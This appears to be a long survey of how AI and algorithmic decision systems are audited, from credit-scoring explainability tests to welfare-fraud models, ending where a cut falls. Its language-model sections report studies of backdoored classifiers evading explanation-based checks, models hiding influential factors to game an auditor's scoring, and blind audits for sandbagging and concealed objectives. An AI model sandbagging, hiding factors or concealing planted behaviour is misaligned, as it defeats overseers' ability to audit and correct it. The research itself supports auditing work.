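For the third task, the researchers improved the ten features that each tool ranked as most important overall and checked whether predicted risk fell. Of 16 SHAP results across the logistic regression, the boosted trees and the larger neural network, 14 beat both random and correlated features. Both failures were on the boosted trees. Permutation importance did well on the logistic regression, but on each of the complex models only one of its three entries beat the comparisons.

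Grouping similar features made much more difference here than it had for refusals. On the complex models, two SHAP tools shared an average of 2.7 features out of ten, but when the researchers sorted the features by description, 8 out of ten fell into the same categories. An auditor can therefore be more confident that a model relies on "recent missed payments" as a category than that it relies on one specific count of them.

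The same tools could also explain much of the change in the model's behaviour on data from another period. Methods designed to explain such changes did no better, even though they had access to a sample of the new data.

No tool was best at everything. SHAP was the safest choice for explaining refusals and describing the whole model, but LIME and permutation importance did about as well at finding features connected to disparities. FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), a policy overview of the project, advises lenders to choose a tool that suits the task and model, and to use knowledge of the underlying data when interpreting its output.

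### Limits of the study

The overview also argues that researchers can evaluate these tools without knowing the correct explanations, which is true for comparing one tool with another or with a random choice. But Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm whether any tool found the most important features. A tool could outperform every alternative and still miss a rule like the lender's ten points for district K, especially if the rule affected few people.

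The study also did not test the three layers as a single audit. The companies completed the tasks separately, and not every company took part in all of them. The researchers changed the companies' code names between chapters to keep them anonymous, so readers cannot follow one company's tools through all three tasks. Nobody had to combine the findings into a verdict on a model, and the results cannot show whether a combination of tools would have caught something that a single tool missed.

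The models were produced by a simpler process than a lender would use, without the repeated fairness reviews that lenders carry out, and their approval ratios ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. Much of the improvement from the automated searches may therefore have been easy to find. The researchers also had to estimate race from names and addresses. The credit bureau required them to hide some feature names, so they could not test the last step of writing a refusal letter, which is turning technical features into reasons an applicant can understand.

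### Benchmarks with known answers

Real data doesn't come with known correct explanations, so Katakam generated three synthetic datasets. Each had 5,000 cases and 20 features, only five or six of which affected the correct label. The label depended on weighted sums of features in the first dataset, on curved functions and products in the second, and mostly on products of pairs of features in the third. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and could then compare every explanation with an answer calculated from the formula used to generate the labels.

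The table shows how well each method ranked the features, where 1 is a perfect match, and what share of its attribution went to features that had no effect on the label. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, filters a network's gradients to keep the patterns that are strongest across the training data.

| Method | Ranking: sums | Ranking: curves and products | Ranking: pairs | Irrelevant: sums | Irrelevant: curves and products | Irrelevant: pairs |
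|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 7% | 24% | 40% |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 16% | 41% | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 25% | 45% | 53% |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 17% | 62% | 63% |

A method that spread its attributions evenly over all 20 features would put 70% to 75% of them on irrelevant ones. LIME came close to that on the second and third datasets. Even SHAP put half of its attribution on irrelevant features on the third. The FinRegLab study could not have measured such false alarms, because nobody knew which of its 652 features were irrelevant.

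However, the answer key describes how Katakam generated the labels, not how the network learned to predict them. The networks fitted their training data perfectly but got about 15% of new cases wrong on the two harder datasets, so they may have learned to use some irrelevant features. An explanation that correctly reported those features would score lower. For a similar reason, Katakam scored only the cases the network classified correctly, but a network can use irrelevant features in those cases too.

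This problem favours a method that filters out weak patterns, but it also makes the filter risky for an audit. A rule that affected very few people could produce only a weak pattern in the full training data, and the filter might remove it.

Katakam also compared the five methods on two real datasets, one on income and one on credit card default. The test replaced each method's highest-ranked features with their average values, retrained the network and measured how much accuracy it lost. All five methods produced nearly the same result, and AGOP-IxG came last on the income data. Katakam attributes the near-tie to the test's use of averaged attributions, which give one ranking for the whole model, whereas the tests on invented data check each explanation separately. The near-tie also shows that a test without known answers may reveal little about methods that differ clearly when the answers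 are known.

Neither Katakam nor the FinRegLab team planted a forbidden rule in a credit model to see whether an auditor would find it. Such a test could use two versions of the lender's formula, one with the ten points for district K and one without. Auditors would examine both without knowing which was which. The researchers could then count how often the auditors found the rule and how often they reported one that was not there. This would also test how well people interpret the tools, which a benchmark that scores only the tools does not measure.

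### Probing a model with impossible cases

Many audit tools work by altering records, and some of the altered records could never occur. El-Mahmoud and colleagues studied this in systems that detect network attacks, where the rules of network traffic can be used to check whether a record is possible. For example, a record cannot have a maximum below its average or contain flags from a different protocol.

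They prove that if two models respond identically to every possible record, an explanation method that queries only possible records must explain both models in the same way, provided its random choices and any other information it uses, such as gradients, are also the same. A method that also queries impossible records can give the two models different explanations.

The same people receive the penalty whether the lender's formula uses the district or the branch office, so an auditor who submits only possible applications cannot tell which input it uses. The auditor has to submit an impossible one, such as an application from a resident of K through another branch.

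El-Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier research in which models detected the artificial records that LIME and SHAP use, and so caused both methods to give misleading explanations. A dishonest lender could defeat the flip test in the same way, with a model that ignored the district whenever it did not match the branch. The auditor should therefore repeat the flip test with the district and branch changed together, so that every application is realistic.

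El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared standard LIME with their repaired version, which also samples its test cases differently. They measured whether features with larger attributions also had a larger effect on the output when replaced by their averages. The correlation changed sign in five of 12 comparisons, including all four that involved a neural network. In those four, LIME's average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07.

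This result shows that a fidelity score can depend heavily on which cases the auditor and the evaluator use, but it doesn't prove that the repaired version is worse. Replacing a feature with its average can itself create an impossible record, and the theorem applies to the scoring of explanations as well as to the explanations. The researchers also changed the sampling and the repairs together, so they cannot separate the two effects.

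In another test with a known answer, they altered network records to mislead the classifier, then checked whether explanations pointed to the altered features. Standard LIME ranked an altered feature first 6.4% of the time. More realistic probing raised this to 15.2% in the repaired version, which still usually ranked an unaltered feature first.

Credit data have similar constraints. A debt-to-income ratio, for example, must change when debt does. When the FinRegLab team altered ten features of each applicant at once, some of the resulting records were unrealistic. The team tried to replace the altered applicants with similar real ones but gave up because the matches were so poor. Its fidelity scores for whole models therefore partly reflect how the models treat combinations of features that real applicants may not have.

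## Tests of audit tools on language models

Suppose the lender replaces its formula with a language model that reads each application as a letter and writes an assessment. The letter has no fixed list of features, and changing the applicant's district may also require changing a street name or an employer. The assessment is a paragraph, so SHAP has no score to divide. The model can also generate an explanation of its decision, which the auditor then has to test. The US guidance on bank models excludes generative AI.

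An auditor can use the earlier methods by turning the text into numbers or restricting the model to a fixed list of answers. Researchers have tested both approaches on models with planted behaviour.

### Recovering planted triggers from text

Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, planted 14 triggers in each of five language models and tested which methods could recover them. Each trigger was a condition on the topic that changed how the model wrote about it. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, all far weaker than the best models of 2026.

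The experiment turned text into numbers as follows:

1. Each model produced thousands of topics about climate, health and gender equality, from 4,179 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 10,544 for the smaller Llama.
2. The same model scored every topic from 1 to 5 on 11 properties, such as how common, controversial or positive it was.
3. The model wrote an explanation of each topic, with an extra instruction whenever the topic's scores met a planted condition.
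4. Software measured each explanation's length, reading difficulty, sentiment and subjectivity, and a language model rated it on three further properties.

The methods under test then worked only with the resulting table of scores.

The simplest instruction asked for several paragraphs on very common topics and one sentence on all others. A harder one asked for several paragraphs if a topic was both uncommon and at least moderately positive. The hardest set also asked for convoluted language on topics that scored 1, 3 or 5, but not 2 or 4, for drawing on several fields. Sovrano counted 14 triggers, each pairing a condition with a property of the text that it affected.

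RuleSHAP, Sovrano's own method, combines SHAP with RuleFit. It calculates SHAP values for the topic scores, makes its trees more likely to split on scores with high SHAP values, and applies a lighter penalty to rules that use those scores. It ranks rules by weight alone, whereas RuleFit ranks rules lower if they cover few cases.

The main measure was mean reciprocal rank at 1, which is the share of triggers that the method's top rule matched exactly.

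| Method | One condition | Two conditions | Scattered values added | All triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.314 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.571 |
| SHAP (features only) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 | about 0.38 |

Across the five models, RuleFit recovered 22 of 70 triggers and RuleSHAP recovered 40. SHAP's figures are for an easier task, because it got credit for ranking a relevant feature first, without stating a rule. Recovery was worst for the most complex triggers, although RuleSHAP did slightly better on triggers with two conditions than on those with one.

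RuleSHAP's advantage nearly disappeared when Sovrano checked whether each method's top rule applied to the same topics as the planted trigger, even if the rule was worded differently. The median correlation was 0.76 for RuleSHAP and 0.75 for RuleFit. RuleSHAP is therefore better at stating the condition but hardly better at finding the affected cases. An auditor may need a method that does both, since a rule based on the lender's branch office can pick out the right applicants even if the model uses a different input.

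The test was also easier than a real audit in one important respect, because the planted conditions used the same 11 scores that the methods received. A real auditor would have to guess which properties to score, and could not recover a trigger that depended on anything else. The auditor would also have many rules to read, since RuleSHAP extracted 2,316 from GPT-4o.

A flip test is difficult here too, because nobody can write a topic that is identical to another except for being more controversial. When the SHAP calculation requires such a topic, RuleSHAP uses the existing topic with the closest scores instead.

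### Attributing a decision to words

If a language model returns probabilities for a fixed list of answers, the auditor can treat each word as a feature, delete some words and see how the probabilities change. Delaunay tested seven models of this kind. On the five faster ones, a SHAP explanation based on 512 combinations of words took 13 to 54 seconds. A general-purpose model that wrote out its reasoning took about 29 seconds for a single answer, so the same explanation would take about four hours.

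To know in advance which words should determine the answer, Delaunay gave the models routine medical notes with instructions, such as classifying a note as "immediate" if it contained the code word "saffron". Some instructions named two code words, requiring either word in some cases and both in others. When either word was enough, about 97% to 99% of the words that SHAP ranked highest were the code words. Deleting one word at a time scored only about 64%, because the remaining code word kept the decision the same.

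However, SHAP values for single words cannot show whether either of two facts is enough for a decision or both are needed. Suppose the lender declines anyone with a missed payment or high debt, and the auditor explains a refusal by comparing an applicant who has both with one who has neither. Each fact gets a SHAP value of 0.5, and it would get the same value if the lender declined only people with both.

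Four queries are enough to tell an "either" rule from a "both" rule. The auditor takes the output with both facts present, subtracts the output with each fact alone, and adds the output with neither. The result is −1 for "either" and +1 for "both". In Delaunay's tests, the sign was correct in at least 98% of cases.

The extra information can help someone using the explanation. One language model predicted another model's decisions correctly 80% of the time with ordinary SHAP values and 98% of the time when it also received the signs for pairs of words. Two of the four predicting models improved substantially, one improved slightly and one did not benefit.

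### Self-explanations as audit evidence

A language model can easily list reasons for its decisions, but the list may be wrong. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it mentions the factors that influenced the decision. An explanation can omit an influential factor, as a refusal letter does when it leaves out district K, or mention a factor that had no effect, as a letter citing the applicant's job may do.

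In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) checked three small language models against SHAP. The models used 21 features to estimate the chance that a Lending Club loan would be repaid, with no training on the loan data. The researchers asked each model whether a feature would affect an application positively, negatively or not at all, and calculated SHAP values for 250 loans.

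All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio made repayment less likely. The SHAP values were consistent with this for two of them, but for Gemma 2 they showed a positive effect for high ratios. The paper's abstract concludes that self-explanations often fail to match SHAP, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. The detailed comparison covers only two features, and the models' answers about the second, the loan's credit grade, broadly matched SHAP. The question was also about lending in general, so a model could answer it from common financial knowledge without describing its own decisions.

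Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, tested models' self-reports more directly. Five commercial models answered questions and then rated the influence of each factor, such as a number in an arithmetic problem, from 0 to 1. The researchers replaced each factor separately, three times, and measured its influence by how often the answer changed. They scored each report as 1 minus the average squared difference between its ratings and the measured influences.

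| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.965 |
| Questions about several passages | 0.783 |
| Questions that test for social bias | 0.709 |
| Questions with unstated reasoning steps | 0.458 |

A model that rated every factor 0.5 would always score at least 0.75, because no rating could be off by more than 0.5. The models' reports were less accurate than this fixed answer on two of the four tasks. The social bias task is the closest to a discrimination audit, since its factors include descriptions of people's race, gender and age.

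Zhang and colleagues also show that an auditor can reward reports that hide influential factors. Each check takes several queries, so an auditor might check factors in proportion to their reported importance. Suppose the district changes the answer half the time. A truthful rating of 0.5 loses an average of 0.083 points per check, because three trials give only a rough estimate. A rating of 0 loses nothing, because the auditor never checks the district.

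An auditor can discourage a model from hiding factors by choosing some checks without looking at its report. In a simulation, a program that maximized its score hid 37% of factors when the auditor used the program's own ratings to choose what to check. When the auditor reserved 10% of the checks for factors chosen independently, about 98% of the program's ratings were truthful. Language models followed the same incentives when the researchers listed the payoff for each possible report, but much less when the researchers only described the rule. These results are better evidence for how to design an audit than for how often current models hide factors.

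Measured influence can be misleading. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a language model's output, and that asking for an explanation may itself affect the decision. An auditor should therefore measure how often trivial edits change the answer, and compare the model's decisions with and without a request for an explanation. Changing one factor at a time also misses factors that can replace each other, as with Delaunay's pairs of code words.

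Some self-explanations are easier to check because they include a prediction. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), a model edits an input, making the smallest change that it predicts will alter its answer. An auditor can then submit the edited input and see whether the answer changes.

There is also evidence that imperfect explanations can be useful. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped both people and other language models predict how it would answer altered questions, although the benefit depended on how the researchers altered them. That may be enough for an ordinary user, but an auditor looking for one forbidden factor needs to know what the explanation leaves out.

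Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, used models' explanations to look for tampering without assuming the explanations were true. They studied text classifiers that an attacker had altered to give a chosen label when the input contained a hidden trigger. Their first check measured how closely the model's short explanation matched the wording of the input, then compared the result with 256 normal cases. In 37 of the 40 combinations of model, dataset and attack they tested, fewer than 2% of attacks got past the check, and it wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of normal inputs. In the worst combination, half the attacks got through.

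The check was much weaker when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing explanations. In a separate test with one model and one dataset, 69% to 92% of attacks went undetected when the researchers allowed false alarms on 10% of normal inputs. More checks reduced this to 46% to 63%, which is still far too high for automatic screening.

Liu and Zou conclude that explanations are "useful traces, not certificates". They separate three claims that an auditor could easily confuse. If the explanation from the lender's model cites a missed payment, the auditor can check whether the letter mentions one, submit only that part of the letter to see whether the model still declines, and change only the payment history to see whether the decision changes. Only the last test addresses whether the missed payment caused the refusal.

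### Behaviour specifications as policy checks

A behaviour specification sets out how a developer wants a language model to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude are public examples. Such a document can serve as the policy layer of an audit, but the auditor must first turn its sentences into tests, as with the lender's rule about addresses. To test "do not flatter the user", an auditor needs a definition of flattery, a set of conversations, a way to score the replies and a pass mark.

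Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained models to show particular behaviours and then tested whether the training had worked. For each behaviour, they used software to generate 50 scenarios likely to bring it out and a language model to score every response from 0 to 10. They then calculated the share of responses that scored at least 5. An auditor could run the same test on a forbidden behaviour and set a maximum share, after checking a sample of the scores by hand.

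Delaunay's code-word instructions are a simpler example, because each has a definite right answer. Most models with at least 3 billion parameters followed the instructions in 85% to 96% of the 300 test cases, but some failures were consistent. When answering a yes-or-no question, Tev1-4B always followed the rule that required both code words, but when choosing from a list of categories, it followed the rule only 48% of the time. Even the largest model often treated "velvetwood" as the code word "velvet".

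A model can also appear to fail because the rule is vague. Delaunay asked whether patients required immediate care, but the answer key counted only life-threatening emergencies. The five models in this test with at least 3 billion parameters also answered yes for 72% to 100% of patients who were urgent but stable. When the question explicitly excluded those patients, the models stopped answering yes for them, and accuracy rose by 15 to 25 percentage points. An auditor should therefore check whether a reasonable reader could have read the rule differently before reporting a breach.

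### Blind audits

In a blind audit, researchers plant a behaviour in a model and give the model to auditors who do not know what the behaviour is. Anthropic ran one in 2025 with a model trained to pursue a hidden objective, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the objective.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder task, set at the UK AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The other three did not sandbag but had quirks, such as switching languages. A second team of three or four people had to identify the sandbagging models.

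| Access | Time allowed | Models classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts, prompts and readings of the model's internal activity | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 |
| Permission to train the models as well | 80 further person-hours | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each of the five models would classify 2.5 correctly on average. In the first phase, the auditors wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging, mainly because the models' odd habits looked suspicious in transcripts. Readings of internal activity correctly pointed to one sandbagging model, but the same odd habits also caused false positives.

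Being able to train the models helped the auditors more. Training on a single worked example was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, and this exposed a sandbagging model that the auditors had missed. But training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. The exercise involved only one team of auditors and a few models, so it cannot provide a reliable detection rate.

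AuditBench makes such exercises repeatable by replacing the human auditors with an AI agent. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a hidden preference for one country's interests, and trained them not to admit to these behaviours. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any guess was right.

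| Tools available to the agent | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from an automated testing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Chat and text completion, with a second model generating varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Chat and an adjustment to the model's internals meant to make it more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

White-box tools did not outperform the best black-box ones, which seems to contradict Casper and colleagues' argument for more access. But the agent often used its tools poorly. When it had to write its own prompts for text completion, it did not use the tool at all in two-thirds of runs. The honesty adjustment led some models to report faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. The result may therefore reflect this agent's limitations as much as the value of white-box access.

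Some white-box tools did help with particular behaviours. One group of models was biased against AI regulation. The agent identified this bias in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, but in 8 when it also had a tool that labels patterns in a model's internal activity. The labels pointed to regulation as a subject, and the agent then confirmed the bias by asking the model about it.

The success rates also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. On the hardest-to-audit group, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Every model had a hidden behaviour and wrong guesses were not penalised, so the benchmark did not measure false accusations, which were the main problem for Taylor and colleagues' auditors. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviour planted by narrow training may be easier to detect than behaviour that develops during ordinary training.

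## Audits of systems in public use

Auditors of a system that a court, shop or city already uses cannot check their findings against a known answer, as researchers can when they have planted a behaviour in a model. Outside auditors also rarely get the model, its past decisions and the later outcomes together, and the layers they can apply depend on which of these they have.

| System | What outsiders had | Whole model | Single decisions | Checks against a standard |
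|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Scores and later reoffending | Surrogates only | None | Error rates by group |
| Amazon search | Pages of search results | Imitation models | SHAP on imitation models | Share of top positions |
| Rotterdam welfare | Model, code and training inputs, but no outcomes | Direct tests of the model | Altered records | Flags by group |
| Amsterdam welfare | Model, code and counts of outcomes by group | Readable model | Contributions read from the model | Error rates by group |
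| New York hiring tools | Published audit reports | None | None | Ratios in the reports |

### COMPAS

The oldest of these disputes began when ProPublica compared COMPAS risk scores with whether defendants went on to reoffend. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, summarizes ProPublica's finding that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and wrongly labelled white defendants low-risk almost twice as often as Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a given score corresponded to the same risk of reoffending in every group.

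Both sides can be right. Suppose a court scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, and 500 people in the first group and 300 in the second later reoffend. The score flags 500 people in the first group, of whom 300 reoffend, and 300 in the second, of whom 180 reoffend. In each group, 60% of the people flagged reoffend. But among people who do not reoffend, the score flags 200 of 500 in the first group (40%) and 120 of 700 in the second (17%). When groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can give them the same share of correct flags, the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. Seeing the formula would not have settled this part of the argument, because the two sides disagreed about which standard the score should meet.

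The other part of the dispute was about how COMPAS calculated its scores, and access to the formula would have helped resolve it. ProPublica's surrogate model included race, but as Rudin objected, this did not show that COMPAS used race. Because Northpointe kept the formula secret, outsiders could not test whether changing one fact in a defendant's record changed the score.

### Amazon's product ranking

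For *How We Analyzed Amazon's Treatment of Its "Brands" in Search Results* (2021), journalists at The Markup, a US news organisation, ran 11,342 popular searches on Amazon on one day in January 2021. They kept the 3,492 that returned at least one product from Amazon's own brands or from a brand sold only on Amazon. They could choose the search terms but could not alter a product's brand or reviews to see whether its position changed.

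Amazon's own products filled 5.8% of the positions on the search results pages but 19.5% of the top positions. Competing brands filled 76.9% of all positions and 20.8% of the top ones, and paid advertisements filled the rest. In about two-thirds of the searches where Amazon put its own product first, that product had a lower star rating than a competitor further down.

Amazon denied favouring its own brands in search. The Markup reported that the company had also told Congress in writing that its algorithm did not use whether a product was a private label as a factor. But 84% of the Amazon products in the top position carried the label "featured from our brands", and Amazon classed these as "merchandising placements" instead of search results. If that is accurate, the ranking model could rank products without using their brand while another part of the system placed Amazon's product above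 them. Shoppers would see the same page either way, so the audit is much weaker evidence about the model than about the page, for which it is good evidence.

To find out what best predicted the top position, The Markup built 1,415 pairs from the first and second unpaid products on a page. It then trained a random forest, a kind of surrogate, to pick the one that Amazon had put first. The forest used seven inputs, including a random number as a control, and was right 73.2% of the time. Retraining it without the brand lowered accuracy by 9.7 percentage points, and leaving out the number of reviews lowered it by 3.3. Leaving out star ratings lowered it by 1.3 points, hardly more than the 0.9 points lost by leaving out the random number. The evidence supports a claim about the brand, but not a ranking of the weaker features.

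Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Rule of Thumb* by re-analysing the same data. They trained five imitation models of about equal accuracy and compared how much each one relied on its inputs.

| Share of total importance | The Markup's forest | Default forest | Logistic regression | Regression with lasso penalty | Regression with squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon brand | 85.3% | 25.5% | 65.0% | 100% | 58.7% |
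| Number of reviews | 5.5% | 24.6% | 4.2% | 0% | 3.2% |
| Sold by Amazon | 5.2% | 8.2% | 17.7% | 0% | 24.5% |
| Random number | 1.0% | 23.3% | 2.7% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Accuracy on test data | 69% | 69% | 71% | 72% | 69% |

The forests and the regressions measure importance differently, so only figures from the same type of model are strictly comparable. SHAP explanations of the five models all put the brand first but ranked the other features differently. Rawal and colleagues argue that a company could discredit such an audit by choosing a different imitation model with equal accuracy. That is a serious problem for any claim about reviews or star ratings, but The Markup's main finding held in all five models. The random number is a useful safeguard. The default forest gave it nearly as much importance as the brand, which is a good reason not to trust that forest's explanation, even though its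 predictions were as good as the others'.

Rawal and colleagues propose their own method instead. It fits a weighted sum of the features to Amazon's recorded choices while repeatedly hiding random features, so each weight reflects how informative a feature is when others are unknown. This method also ranks the brand first, and it often ranks "sold by Amazon" second. They present the second result as something that imitation models had hidden, but two of their own regressions also rank "sold by Amazon" second, and The Markup had found it the best single predictor after the brand, with an accuracy of 61.5%. Removing it from the full forest reduced accuracy only slightly because the two features overlap, as Amazon itself sells nearly all of its own brands. The weighted sum is also a simple model of Amazon's behaviour, and a different form of model might have produced a different ranking.

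None of these methods can establish that Amazon's software uses the brand to rank products. The Markup had no data on returns or sales and only limited data on clicks, and it left out price because products came in different sizes. Amazon's brands could rank high because they do well on one of those measures. The journalists also searched only while logged out, on desktop computers with Washington, D.C., addresses, so the figures may not describe what a regular customer sees on a phone. Two years later, the US Federal Trade Commission made the same accusation in a lawsuit, according to The Markup's *Amazon's Advantage*. A court can order a company to produce internal documents, which could show whether the software uses the brand.

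### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, and officials investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Investigators could check bank statements or visit homes, and some people had their benefits cut over small errors. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model itself and published their analysis in 2023, after nearly two years of requests and negotiations.

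The city handed over the code, a list of the variables and their importance, and eventually the trained model, a set of 500 boosted decision trees with 315 inputs. It refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead. But the file with the charts accidentally included the underlying records, without names or postcodes, and the reporters kept them for the analysis.

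With the model and realistic records, Braun and colleagues could run two of the policy checks described earlier. They compared how often the model flagged different groups in the training data, counting a score in the top 10% as a flag. For the flip test, they made two copies of the data, for example one listing everyone as a man and one listing everyone as a woman, and scored both.

The two checks often gave different results. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the flagged as in the data overall, but just 1.09 times as common as expected when only parenthood changed. Most of the gap therefore came from other characteristics that parents tend to share. By contrast, the gender gap grew when only gender changed. Women's average score went from 0.01 higher than men's to almost 0.02 higher, and the model was then 1.25 times as likely to flag someone recorded as a woman. On synthetic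 records that imitated the real ones, being a woman still raised a person's score, but comparing only group outcomes would have missed this penalty because the model flagged men slightly more often overall.

Language had a larger effect. Changing everyone's recorded Dutch skills from strong to poor made the model 2.2 times as likely to flag them. The reporters also changed several facts at once, guided by interviews with people the city had investigated. The model was more than five times as likely to flag someone with the profile of a migrant mother as someone with the profile of a single Dutch man. Some altered records may describe people who are very unlikely to exist, such as a person over 60 with a very young child, so the exact size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

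Several of the most damaging findings came from the data and documents rather than from the decision trees. Age was by far the most important variable, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Many recipients had the language code "0", and the city did not know what it meant. The inputs included caseworkers' subjective notes, some of which commented on physical appearance. The city's own evaluation found that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud. The code included a script to check whether some groups were over-represented among the people flagged, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

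The model file alone did not determine how many people the city would flag, because that also depended on the score threshold. About half of the people in the training data had a record of some violation, compared with 21% in a random sample of recipients, so scores in the training data were high. With a threshold based on that data, the model flagged 26% of the records altered to fit the migrant mother, and with the reporters' estimate of the threshold in real use, it flagged nearly 50%. The city also selected other people for investigation at random or by theme, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood.

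The city did not release the outcomes of past investigations, so the reporters could not compare error rates the way ProPublica had for COMPAS. They could show that the model penalized people for weak Dutch language skills, but not whether it wrongly flagged them more often than others. The outcomes would have been doubtful evidence anyway, since investigators find more fraud in the groups they investigate most.

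Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. According to the version of the story that the Rainforest Journalism Fund republished, the city had already paused the model in 2021, after government-backed auditors warned that some of the data could bias the results and that people could not tell whether the model had flagged them. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) instead credits the investigation with forcing the city to suspend the model. The reporters contributed by measuring a problem that the earlier auditors had identified as a risk.

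### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these faults from the start. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to select welfare applications for investigation, which caseworkers had done until then. The city used an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality and age. It trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

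Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes unusually broad access, including to the code and several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual outcomes, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group. The reporters had to trust those totals. The city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results, but the differences did not change the conclusions.

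Before using the model on live cases, the city ran it on a year of recent applications and had staff re-examine the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results depended on the definition of fairness:

| Measure for the first model | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
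| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants by the second measure and everyone else by the other three. Fairness measures also conflicted in the COMPAS dispute, but here the city had to choose one itself. It chose the third, reasoning that every group should bear an equal share of unnecessary investigations.

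Anyone could see how the 15 inputs contributed to a score, but the formula did not reveal these gaps in error rates, because nationality was not an input and error rates depend on what investigators later find. An interpretable model makes the overall logic and individual decisions easier to explain, but auditors still need data on outcomes to check whether error rates differ between groups.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The model wrongly flagged men and non-Dutch applicants more often, whereas the caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch applicants more often. To correct the model, the city changed how much its training cases counted. It gave less weight to applicants with a non-Western nationality whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight to those whose applications had not, and it did the opposite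 for applicants with a Western nationality. After retraining, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups. But the groups differed more than before in the share of flags that were wrong, and full-time parents, a group the city had not checked, fared worse.

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Its bias had reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others. It also sent more people to investigators than before, without being noticeably better at choosing whom to investigate. In November, the alderman responsible stopped the project.

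Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but the low threshold does not obviously explain why the bias reversed. Chance may partly explain the reversal. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men and 18.3% of the women (a relative difference of 22%), the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from slightly below zero to about 7 percentage points. A pilot of that size may be too small to prove a moderate bias, though it can show that a model is not clearly fair.

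The city's account is more favourable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a municipal research site, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the bias analysis was inconclusive. The sources also disagree about whether caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot. The Pulitzer Center article says they did, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced them, so nobody could compare the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, any claim that the model beat the old method relies on caseworkers' results from an earlier period, when the applicants may have been different.

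The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the Dutch Algorithm Register describes three steps after the model flagged an application: one employee checked whether it needed investigation, a second investigated it, and a third made the decision. Staff could also refer applications that the model had not flagged. The published error rates therefore measure how the model distributed flags among applicants, not who lost benefits. An audit of final decisions would need records of how often each employee disagreed with the model.

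A council of welfare recipients and their advocates persuaded the city to drop age and other variables from the model, but still opposed the project. It argued that processing everyone's data to find the roughly 3% of applications that were fraudulent was disproportionate, an objection that no test of the model could settle. Stopping the project did not remove the bias, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, disadvantaged women and Dutch applicants.

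### New York City's Local Law 144

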